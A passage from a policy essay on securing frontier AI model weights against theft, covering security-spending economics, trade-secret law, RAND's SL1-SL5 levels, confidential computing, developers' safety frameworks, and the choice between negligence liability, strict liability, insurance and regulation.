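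The assumption about diminishing returns fits badly with defence against intelligence services. A developer might spend its first $200 million on locks, staff checks and monitoring and still be vulnerable to a state that can bribe an engineer or tamper with a server before delivery. The chance of a successful theft drops sharply only once the developer has closed most of the routes. A developer that weighs each step separately might never get that far, because the early steps would seem to reduce the risk too little to justify their cost.

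More importantly for hazardous models, L in the original result covers only the firm's own loss. Gordon and Loeb later extended the model with two colleagues to include losses that fall on others. They found that including these losses can raise the best level of spending by up to 37% of the expected external loss. In the example, the expected external loss is 5% of $50 billion, or $2.5 billion, which could justify up to about $920 million of extra spending. With the smooth curve above, the increase is $355 million. The 37% rule is therefore no reason to think that a developer's private security budget is large enough.

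### How large the owner's own loss could be

A frontier developer can reply that $2 billion is far too low an estimate of L. A leak could give competitors its main advantage, drive away customers who no longer trust it with their data, and bring in regulators. If the control costs $300 million and lowers the probability of a leak by 4 percentage points, the owner would buy it once L exceeded $7.5 billion. *Anthropic* (Rolfes 2026) discusses what the company would have to show investors to justify a valuation of $965 billion. If a leak would reduce that value by even 1%, the control would be worthwhile for Anthropic alone. The company could also afford it, since it had about $131 billion on hand according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a reading of its stock-market prospectus.

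Regulators can cost developers a lot of money. Fatimah reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos models over concerns that they could help hackers. No weights had leaked in that case, and a developer whose hazardous model had leaked could hardly expect gentler treatment.

So for the largest developers, much expensive security probably pays for itself. They may still want less security than society would, depending on the next control available. Suppose that after the first control, a second would cost $1 billion and cut the chance of a leak from 1% to 0.5%. The table shows who would want which controls.

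| Owner's loss (L) | External harm (H) | Owner buys | Society wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $50 billion | neither | first only |
| $10 billion | $50 billion | first only | first only |
| $100 billion | $50 billion | first only | first only |
| $100 billion | $500 billion | first only | both |
| $250 billion | $500 billion | both | both |

The gap closes when the owner's loss, L, is large enough to justify every control worth buying for society, even if L is smaller than the external harm. If L is $10 billion, the owner makes the same choice that society would, although other people stand to lose five times as much. But if the external harm rises to $500 billion, even an owner with $100 billion at stake turns down the second control, which would save the owner $500 million and society $3 billion.

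The reply also assumes that the developer would bear the loss. A theft harms its reputation and leads regulators to act only if the theft becomes known. If a leak would cost the developer $20 billion if it became public but nothing if it stayed secret, and it has a 10% chance of becoming public, the expected L is back to $2 billion. An intelligence service would keep its theft secret and, if it used the model for hacking, would take no customers from the developer. L can therefore be smallest for the thefts that worry governments most. Monitoring makes this worse in one respect, because a developer that gets better at detecting thefts is more likely to have one to announce.

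Even public embarrassment may hurt developers less than they say. The Claude Code leak and the unauthorised access to Mythos became news in spring 2026, yet in June investors were discussing a valuation of Anthropic near $1 trillion. Neither incident exposed weights, so this is weak evidence about the effects of a weight leak.

Developers may also care about H for its own sake. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology. Companies list every conceivable danger in such documents, so the warning is weak evidence of the size of H, but Anthropic cannot claim to have overlooked the risk. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to look like a normal business to investors.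 If so, it may spend more than the simple model predicts. In the original example, an owner that counted each dollar of harm to others as 11 cents of its own losses would already buy the $300 million control.

Competition can weaken that concern for others. A developer that spends $1 billion on a security control its rivals do without has $1 billion less for chips, and the control may slow its staff's work. The developer may reasonably fear that a less careful company will take the lead.

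The argument from self-interest is weakest for smaller companies. A company worth $500 million that holds the weights of a hazardous model, perhaps as a contractor or a host, cannot lose more than $500 million, however much harm a leak does. Shavell's reasoning about thieves without money also applies to such a company. The first control would save it at most $20 million, so even concern for its reputation would not make it spend $300 million on that control.

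## The security that trade-secret law asks for and the security a hazardous model needs

Trade-secret law gives owners one more reason to spend money on security. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects only owners who have taken "reasonable measures", so a developer that left its weights unprotected would have no claim under it against whoever took them. The EU directive similarly requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances". American courts have read the requirement as demanding less than strong security. If courts did demand strong security, existing law could achieve much of what a security duty would.

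### What counts as reasonable

*Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries*, a 1991 decision of the federal appeals court in Chicago, is a standard statement of how much security trade-secret law requires. Rockwell, which made printing presses, accused a competitor of using its drawings of spare parts. It kept the drawings in a vault and made employees promise secrecy, but it also gave copies to outside manufacturers and let them keep them. Judge Richard Posner ruled that the case should go to trial because a jury could find these precautions good enough. He wrote that "perfect security is not optimum security", since every precaution costs money and gets in the way of work.

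An older case is even closer to the problem of weights. In 1969 two photographers flew over a chemical plant that DuPont was building in Texas and took pictures of it before it had a roof. An expert could have worked out a secret process from the pictures. In *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), another appeals court held that an owner need not guard against "the unanticipated, the undetectable, or the unpreventable methods of espionage now available".

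Both rulings make sense in a dispute between companies. It would be wasteful to make DuPont roof over a building site to stop something the photographers had no right to do. But an intelligence service that wanted a hazardous model would use the methods that DuPont did not have to guard against.

How much security is reasonable also depends on the secret's value to its owner. A court would expect more protection for a frontier model than for a customer list, but it would not consider the harm a leak could do to other people. A small research model that helps design dangerous viruses but has no paying customers is worth little commercially, so its owner could probably satisfy a court with passwords and a confidentiality agreement.

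Courts apply the test only after the weights have leaked and the owner has sued. Suppose a developer leaves its weights on an unprotected server and a criminal group copies them. A court may well decide that the weights were never a trade secret. The developer then loses its claim, but it pays no fine and no judge orders it to improve its security. The criminals still have the model, and the ruling does not help a hospital they attack with it.

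The threat of losing a trade-secret claim matters only if the claim is worth something. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of stealing the weights, and the developer would then win $400 million in court. The right to sue is worth $8 million on average, so a developer that thinks only of its finances would spend at most $8 million to preserve it. A claim against a foreign intelligence service is worth almost nothing, so the threat of losing it gives the developer almost no extra reason to defend against such a service.

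### Who might steal the weights, and how

The five security levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It sorted attackers into five classes by the people, money and skill behind an operation, and matched each class with the level of security needed to stop it.

They also listed 38 ways to get at the weights, in nine families:

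- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- stealing or guessing login credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for instance by finding a forgotten copy
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation
- eavesdropping, or reaching computers that have no network connection
- physical break-ins
- tampering with suppliers' products
- recruiting, bribing or threatening people

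Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. Strong defenses against one family of attacks do not make up for weak defenses against another, because a firewall does not stop a bribed engineer who already has access.

The experts estimated each method's chance of success in a single operation against an ordinary technology company with basic security. They gave a criminal syndicate a 60 to 80% chance of succeeding through bribery, and the most capable states more than 80%. They gave a syndicate at most a 20% chance of succeeding by planting a spy among the job applicants, compared with 40 to 60% for a standard operation by a leading state and more than 80% for a top-priority state operation. These figures are rounded opinions, and "success" means only that the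 attacker gets closer to the weights. But the contrast between the two methods helps explain why a company can be fairly safe from criminals and still be vulnerable to a state. Eight of the 38 methods are probably available only to state-level attackers.

### From SL1 to SL5

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table gives some of the measures that RAND adds at each one.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the added measures |
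|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Limits on access, access logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops, strong encryption, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, no direct reading of the weights, background checks, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated machines, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
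| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, armed guards, nobody working alone, eight layers |

An independent layer is one that should still hold if every other layer fails. In confidential computing, a chip decrypts data only inside a sealed area and can prove which program is running there.

A developer at SL2 would very probably pass the reasonable-measures test because it encrypts its weights, controls who can use them and brings in outsiders to look for weaknesses. But SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks at that level. The developer could therefore win a lawsuit against an engineer who stole the weights, even though its security had little chance of stopping the theft.

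SL3 deals with insiders mainly by keeping them away from the files. Researchers can query the model or train it further, but only through software that makes copying hard. At most 20 people can make a full copy, and each copy needs the approval of several people, including a senior executive. The company screens staff with access every six months and teaches everyone to report odd behaviour. Such reports can help. A US Defense Department study found that colleagues had noticed something worrying beforehand in almost 40% of cases in which an employee was convicted of taking data.

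The limit on outgoing data, at SL4, makes use of the one real weakness of weights from a thief's point of view, their size. RAND suggests that the data leaving the protected machines in a year should add up to no more than about 5% of the size of the weights. For the one-terabyte model of the earlier examples, that is 50 gigabytes a year:

- the whole file, 1,000 gigabytes: 20 years
- the file rounded to half a byte per weight, 500 gigabytes: 10 years
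- a quarter of the rounded file, 125 gigabytes: 2.5 years

The last line matters because in some designs a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. Even so, 2.5 years is far longer than the 13 minutes a fast connection would take without a limit.

Customers' answers have to leave the same machines. A server that writes 1,000 words a second sends out about 6 kilobytes a second, or 189 gigabytes a year, nearly four times the limit. The developer could raise the limit for traffic that a filter recognises as ordinary text, but a thief could try to disguise the weights as text. The experts argued heatedly about the limit. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous for normal use. It seems much easier to apply to a model that the developer has not released, since no customers are using it.

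Experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about what would stop a state. A few thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A legislator who wanted to require protection against states would have to choose between these views with very little public evidence, since states rarely reveal which defences stopped them. RAND did not say which models need which level, and called its lists a starting point that security teams should adapt.

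SL3 looks like the sensible minimum for a hazardous model, because criminal syndicates are willing to do harm and hard to deter with lawsuits. Whether SL4 or SL5 is necessary depends on what new capabilities the model would give a state.

### Work on SL5 since 2024

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security agencies. In a later plan for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, members of the same research effort proposed a government-led sprint covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. The National Security Agency, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test AI systems by attacking them every quarter.

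The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has since turned the top level into a draft standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the opponent as the equivalent of 1,000 people who work for years with up to $1 billion and know techniques years ahead of public research. The draft would put everything that touches the weights into "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Data that exceeds an enclave's outgoing limit would have to travel on encrypted drives.

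The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In its draft, it thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, but notes that they do not necessarily endorse the draft.

In *AI Security Priorities*, the research agenda from July 2026, experts ranked a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important task, ahead of any technical measure. Confidential computing came fourth and tamper-proof hardware for weights eighth. Neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which counted effort and difficulty as well as money. Less demanding projects, such as shared guidance and incident response plans, ranked higher. The experts apparently regard the strongest protections as important but hard to achieve.

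### What developers have promised

Google DeepMind uses the RAND scale directly in the 17 April version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks from its models. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company raised its standard for misuse risks from SL2 to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. IFP had criticised the earlier promise of SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. The update partly addresses that criticism, but the new standard is still not designed to stop a state.

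Google's September 2025 framework sets a higher level, SL4, for a model that could fully automate the work of the company's AI research teams, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports. There is a case for this order of priorities. A large state that wants biological weapons already has scientists who could work on them, so a stolen model would help it less than it would help a small group, while a model that speeds up AI research would be valuable to any state. The weakness in this argument is that a state may lose a stolen model to others. The CIA lost its own hacking tools to an insider, and strangers were still using some of them years later.

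Anthropic originally made a stronger promise, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The company substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates recommendations for the whole industry from a roadmap for the company itself. The change is partly a response to the difficulty RAND described, that a single company may be unable to stop a determined state, but it also leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to.

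Anthropic has adopted some of the measures on RAND's list. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights. It aimed these protections at most criminals and other non-state attackers, and said they did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that targeted the company specifically.

The second version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from 2025. IFP complained that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Without a stated security level, outsiders cannot tell which attackers OpenAI means to stop.

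Meta is also among the twelve developers in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models. But a published policy can contain very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve such policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many policies said only that a company "may consider" an important step. A company that matched its best rival on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards alone don't explain the low scores.

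These scores rate written policies rather than actual security, and they predate the 2026 revisions. A developer may protect its weights better than its policy promises, particularly since security teams have good reasons not to publish details. It may also protect them worse, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. Seven of the twelve policies scored zero for internal audit. The analysis of Google's framework found that it still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited outside accountability. Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports, which is a much weaker check on security than trying to break in.

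Improving security checks is partly a technical problem. *AI Security Priorities* concludes that regulators and companies still lack practical ways to verify whether a developer meets a security standard, and that no commercial testing team can fully imitate a top state attacker. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests and would benefit if developers had to buy more of them. The paper discloses this, and reviewers without a financial interest examined its recommendations. The claim about state attackers is still plausible, because a private company cannot legally bribe or threaten a client's staff as a spy might.

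### Making a stolen copy useless

Some engineers accept that thieves may copy the file and want to make the copy useless. Encryption alone almost achieves this, because encrypted weights are unreadable without the key, and nobody can guess a 256-bit key by trying the possibilities. But the chips need readable weights to run the model, so the key has to be somewhere nearby. The key is only 32 bytes long, so an employee who could never carry out a terabyte of weights unnoticed could copy it onto a slip of paper.

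Confidential computing keeps the key away from people. In outline:

1. The developer stores the weights only in encrypted form.
2. A chip proves to the developer's key server that it is genuine and is running an approved program.
3. The server sends the key in a form that only this chip can read.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside its sealed area, runs the model and lets out only the answer.

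Someone who copies the file from a disk then has nothing useful. Someone who steals the whole machine loses the readable weights when the power goes off, and the developer can refuse to send the key again. This is the closest that engineering comes to a recall, and it works only if the developer sets it up before the theft. It fails if an attacker extracts readable weights from even one chip, because the attacker can then share them as freely as any other file.

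In 2024, RAND described the version of this technology for AI chips as not ready for production. Major cloud providers and chip makers now offer it, and *AI Security Priorities* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring it to the systems that answer customers. It also describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. Most of the effort goes into protecting finished models while they run, although a copy stolen during training would be just as useful to a thief.

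Today's chips also fall short of what SL5 would need. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of their protection, and that manufacturers do not promise that the chips will resist physical attack. Current systems also do not prevent an attacker from combining permitted operations to extract data. For example, a program that reads one weight is harmless if run once, but an attacker could run it a trillion times to copy the whole model.

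A more ambitious design is the secure weight module, a sealed device that would hold the weights and do all the model's calculations. It would have no operating system to hack and would accept only a few kinds of request. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in similar devices, but those contain fairly simple chips, while a weight module needs a full AI processor. *AI Security Priorities* predicts that the module will take several years to reach production. Companies in the field estimate that protection against physical attack by a state would take 18 months to four years to develop. The designers want the module to slow a model down by less than 10%.

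Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation, so hardware can protect a released model's original weights much better than it can protect the model's abilities.

### What top-level security costs

The obvious objection, which Posner made, is that extravagant precautions make it harder to do the work that produced the secret. This is a bigger problem than the cost of security staff. RAND suggests a security team of about 100 people for SL4. At an assumed $500,000 each, they would cost $50 million a year, a small sum for a frontier developer.

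Buildings cost far more. IFP estimates that SL5 data centres would require tens of billions of dollars and argues that they are unlikely to exist without government support. It says no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority attack by a highly capable state. The buildings and chips also take years to plan, so a developer that waits until it needs them will not have them in time.

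Suppose that SL5 cost $30 billion and lowered the chance of a leak by four percentage points. It would be worth the money only if a leak would do more than $750 billion of harm. If it lowered the chance by 20 points, the threshold would be $150 billion. The earlier example of a biological weapon put the expected harm of a leak at over $65 billion. At $65 billion, SL5 would have to lower the chance by about 46 points to pay for itself. One secure data centre could spread the cost over many models and many years, but the calculation still suggests keeping SL5 for a very small number of models.

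Lost time may matter even more to a company racing its competitors. At SL4, changes to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours so that several people can review them, and the security team can overrule product managers. At SL5, engineers may not break a security rule even to fix an outage that affects customers. Thiergart and colleagues warn that their limits on data transfer might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. As a speculative workaround, they mention sending drives between buildings every day.

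Some of the lost research would be safety research. Scientists who study what goes on inside a model often need to read its weights directly, and much of the popular software for this does not meet even the SL3 rules. They could work in a sealed room with no network connection, but fewer of them could take part and the work would be slower. This drawback of high security grows with the danger of the model, because the most hazardous models most need study.

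Supporters of SL5 reply that developers can prepare now and impose the strictest rules later. The task force wants a developer to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and IFP wants the tools ready even if nobody uses all of them at once. This would avoid years of unnecessary disruption, though somebody would still have to pay for the buildings in advance.

The six months needed to reach SL5 are a problem if the developer discovers only after training that its model is hazardous. Open-weight models have recently been six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. A developer that began the switch on the day it found a dangerous hacking ability might reach SL5 just as anyone could download a model with the same ability. To get much benefit from SL5 against that danger, the developer would have to decide to switch before training, based on a forecast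 of the model's abilities.

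## Liability to victims or security rules set in advance

Liability can encourage developers to protect hazardous models before a leak without lawmakers prescribing how. A developer that expects victims to sue has a reason to improve its security now, and it can look for the cheapest way to do so. In an earlier example, a hospital spent $30 million rebuilding after an attack with a stolen model, and trade-secret law gave it no claim for that money. Negligence law would determine whether the hospital could make the developer pay.

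### Suing a careless developer

A victim who sues for negligence has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) concludes that developers already have a duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property, even without legislation on AI. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as an article in Lawfare explains, so the hospital needs no contract with the developer.

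Purely financial losses are harder to recover. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that negligence law covers them only in narrow circumstances. The family of a patient who died because the hospital's systems were down would have a good claim, while a supplier that lost a month's orders would probably have none. It is unclear whether the hospital could recover its own $30 million, because courts have disagreed about whether wiped data counts as damaged property. None of them could use the stricter rules on defective products, because those rules apply to things a company has sold or distributed, and the weights were stolen.

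A court decides whether the developer was careless by comparing the cost of a missing precaution with the harm it would have prevented. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), leaving out a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the probability of the harm times its size. The $300 million control from the earlier examples would have cut the chance of a leak by four percentage points, and a leak would have cost other people $50 billion. The control would therefore have prevented $2 billion in expected harm, so leaving it out would be negligent. Trade-secret law doesn't count the $50 billion, so negligence law comes much closer to requiring what society would want the developer to spend.

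Few jurors will work through a formula. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey expect courts to give a lot of weight to what other companies do, so a developer that skips a common precaution would probably be found negligent. This helps victims less when the whole industry is lax. Hand ruled in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that an entire industry can be negligent, in a case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios. But a victim would need expert witnesses to say what better security looked like, and Ramakrishnan points out that many outside experts used to work for the large developers and probably still hold shares in them.

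Causation may be the hardest part of a victim's claim. The victim must show that reasonable security would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If the missing control would have cut the chance of a leak from 5% to 1%, it would have prevented four out of five leaks, so the victim can show causation. But if a government had an 80% chance of stealing the weights under the developer's actual security and would have had a 50% chance under reasonable security, better security would have stopped only three in eight successful thefts. The victim would then lose, even though the developer was plainly careless. Some states let patients recover damages when a doctor's mistake costs them a chance of a cure, but courts have rarely extended this rule beyond medical cases.

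The victim must also connect the attack to the stolen model. Attackers have no reason to reveal which model they used, and the developer will argue that an open-weight model would have worked just as well.

The developer's most natural defence is that the thief did the harm. The nearest precedent comes from the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida. His widow sued the federal government, alleging that the spores came from a badly guarded Army laboratory. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a laboratory holding such material has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. The government later settled for $2.5 million. Ramakrishnan cites the ruling to argue that a developer could be liable if an insider stole badly protected weights and used them to kill people.

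Other courts may be less receptive. In *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), North Carolina's highest court refused to hold gun owners liable after a relative took one of their guns and shot someone. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey think states may split over AI as they have over guns. Most American courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling a crime if the crime was reasonably foreseeable. Developers that publish warnings about misuse make foreseeability easier to prove, though they can reply that the worst kinds of misuse have never happened.

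### Strict liability, punitive damages and insurance

In *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*, law professor Gabriel Weil proposes applying strict liability to frontier AI, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Under this rule, people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger must pay for the injuries they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes a similar case.

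Strict liability can apply even when thieves cause the harm. In 1973 thieves blew up an explosives store near Anchorage to hide an earlier theft, and the blast damaged buildings up to two miles away. The Alaska Supreme Court held in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978) that the companies responsible for the store had to pay, no matter how carefully they had guarded it. A judge might still decide that weights are more like guns than explosives, because they do nothing until someone runs them. Ramakrishnan reports that courts have generally refused to impose strict liability on sellers of dangerous items, as opposed to users.

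Ramakrishnan also opposes strict liability on policy grounds. A developer that releases a useful model creates benefits it is never paid for, and it may hold the model back if it has to pay for every misuse. This argument is reasonable for releases but weak for leaks, since nobody benefits from careless storage.

A more serious problem arises when the harm exceeds everything the developer owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety regimes. The table shows the total cost of each choice in millions of dollars, including the cost of the regime itself. The negligence figures assume that a developer meeting the court's standard pays no damages.

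| Regime and its cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer, strict liability | Developer, court expects advanced regime | Developer, court expects comprehensive regime | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, $0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | 60 | 60 | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 200 | 400 |

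Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic regime, because it cannot lose more than $5 billion. Under negligence law it adopts the advanced regime if the court expects that regime, since complying removes the rest of its liability. But if the court expects the comprehensive regime, the developer's cheapest choice is still the basic one. Complying would be cheapest only if the developer had more than $30 billion in assets. On these figures, negligence law gives the developer too small an incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, though Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive is significant.

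Weil proposes to deal with limited assets by charging developers for catastrophes that have not happened. In a smaller case, where the developer can still pay, the court would add punitive damages for the larger disaster that the same conduct risked. Suppose that careless storage of a model creates:

- a 10% chance of a leak that does $50 million of provable harm
- a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, for which no company could pay

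The second risk costs society $1 billion on average. To make the developer bear that cost, a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages to the $50 million award whenever the smaller leak occurred, since 10% of $10 billion is $1 billion. The punitive damages would be 200 times the ordinary damages. The US Supreme Court suggested in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the ordinary damages, or $450 million in this case, would be constitutional.

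Even if the courts relaxed that limit, the proposal would work only if small disasters came first and someone traced them to the developer. No theft of a frontier model has been confirmed so far, and the first one could be catastrophic. Chen and colleagues reach a similarly mixed result in an economic model of liability for AI products. In their model, damages above the actual harm can make society better off in ordinary cases, but for extreme risks liability cannot achieve the best outcome, and regulation can do better.

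Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. An insurer that might have to pay for a leak would want to inspect the developer's security, and it could charge careless developers more. American nuclear plants must already carry insurance, through a shared scheme that can pay about $16 billion after an accident. Congress did not treat this insurance as a substitute for regulation, and federal inspectors also visit the plants.

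Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can act as regulators, partly because of cyber insurance's record. A reply published by the Institute for Law & AI describes several start-ups competing to help insurers price AI risk. Its author, who works for one of them, leaves open whether insurers will spread good practices or settle for box-ticking. State-backed attacks are a particular difficulty. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging ones from standard cyber policies, presumably because one such attack could bankrupt the insurers.

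### Permission first or payment afterwards

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed describe the choice more generally. A property rule forbids taking something without the owner's consent, while a liability rule lets someone take or damage it and then pay a price that a court sets. For example, someone who wants to live in a house must persuade its owner to sell, but a government that wants to build a road through it can take the land and pay compensation.

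An injunction protects a trade secret with a property rule. Once strangers have copied the weights, the owner can only ask for money, so the thief has in effect replaced the property rule with a liability rule. Calabresi and Melamed thought the law needs criminal penalties, on top of compensation, to stop thieves from doing this whenever they like.

If negligence law is the public's only protection from a leak, the public has only a liability rule, which lets a developer run the risk without asking anyone and pay for the harm later. Calabresi and Melamed usually recommend a liability rule when the parties can't negotiate, and a developer can't negotiate with millions of strangers. But their recommendation assumes that a court can value the harm and collect the money. A $500 million company that causes $50 billion of harm pays at most one cent per dollar. A security duty works more like a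 property rule, with the legislature setting the conditions on which the public accepts the risk.

Their third category, inalienability, covers things that even a willing owner may not transfer. A law that deals only with theft would include no such limit, so a developer could be required to guard a hazardous model from thieves but remain free to publish the same weights the next day. The public would then gain very little from the security. A legislature would also have to decide whether developers may publish such weights, or accept that the security duty helps only while the developer wants to keep them private.

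### Shavell's test for leaked weights

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) proposes a test for choosing between liability and safety rules set in advance. Liability works well when the company understands the risk better than a regulator does, can pay for the harm and is likely to be sued for it. The choice also depends on how much each system costs to run.

Developers know far more than any official about their own networks, staff and models, which favours liability. But the risk of theft also depends on the thieves, and the National Security Agency knows more than any company about what foreign intelligence services can do. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey warn that some developers might also discount serious risks because of idiosyncratic views. The threat of a lawsuit does little to influence someone who is sure nothing will go wrong.

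Liability can even leave developers knowing less about their own risks. Ramakrishnan explains that a company that investigates its risks creates evidence for the people who later sue it. A developer that searches its old logs may find a theft and have to explain why it missed it. If it never looks, it can truthfully say it knows of none. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for and disclose the harm they cause, but doubts that any change to liability would fully solve the problem. On balance, the question of who knows more favours letting developers choose their own security measures and letting the government decide which attackers those measures must stop.

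Whether the developer can pay depends on the size of the harm. Anthropic, with about $131 billion on hand, could pay for a leak that caused $50 billion in harm. At $10 million per death, an attack that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, about ten times investors' valuation of the company. Ramakrishnan also fears that a developer already facing ruinous claims would race even faster towards a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Developers' limited ability to pay is a clear reason to prefer regulation for catastrophes and for almost any hazardous model held by a small company.

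The chance of escaping a lawsuit matters a great deal for leaks. Assume strict liability, and suppose that victims have a 50% chance of learning about the leak, a 50% chance of tracing the attack to the stolen model and a 40% chance of winning and collecting. The developer then pays in one case out of ten. The $300 million control saves it:

- $80 million of its own expected losses
- 10% of $2 billion, or $200 million, in expected payments to victims

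The total is $280 million, so the developer narrowly decides against buying the control. If it paid in one case out of five, the control would save it $480 million, and it would buy the control without a rule requiring it. Liability can therefore work even when most victims never collect. But the chance of a successful suit after a secret theft by an intelligence service is probably far below one in ten. Harm can also come years later, as with the CIA's leaked code, and by then a victim's claim may have expired or the company may no longer exist. This factor supports regulation, much more strongly when spies steal the model than when criminals use it openly.

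Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors must be paid every year. A restaurant regulator has to visit thousands of harmless kitchens, but only a handful of companies develop hazardous models, so a regulator of their security could be small. *After Mythos* (Rosen and Covino, 2026) recommends that Congress give CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year for all of its work, and inspecting a few developers' security should take only part of that. A single large leak could lead to lawsuits in many states under different rules, so relying on liability seems to save little here.

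Shavell thought a legislature could combine liability with regulation. An owner whose building meets the fire code can still be negligent for blocking an exit. For model weights, the law could require, as a minimum, the precautions that a regulator can specify and check, and leave the rest to negligence suits. Neither the rules nor the suits would pay for shared research. An article from the Institute for Law & AI, whose author wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, concedes that liability cannot solve public-good problems such as safety research. Tamper-proof hardware for weights raises the same problem, because a developer that pays to invent it cannot keep all the benefit.

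### Treating weights like anthrax, uranium or state secrets

People who want security mandates usually start from national security. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that leading AI companies are "more like private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs" than ordinary businesses, and that asking them to defend themselves against a determined state is "a recipe for failure". Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want Washington to treat AI companies' security as "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision".

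Arnold would leave low-risk models unregulated and require safety tests and weight protection for intermediate ones. The most dangerous models would need government-audited data centres and vetted staff, and would become state secrets. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly proposes official hazard levels, based on those for nuclear sites and biological laboratories, with independent examiners working inside the companies.

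*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, whose founders had all decided that market forces would not produce enough security. In the strictest of the report's four options for AI, Congress would create a new regulator. Developers of high-risk models would register them and submit security plans, government hackers would test the defences, and the regulator could suspend a developer's operations. The researchers rate this option highest for security and likely compliance but worst for the burden on industry. These ratings are their judgments, since nobody has tried any of the options on AI developers.

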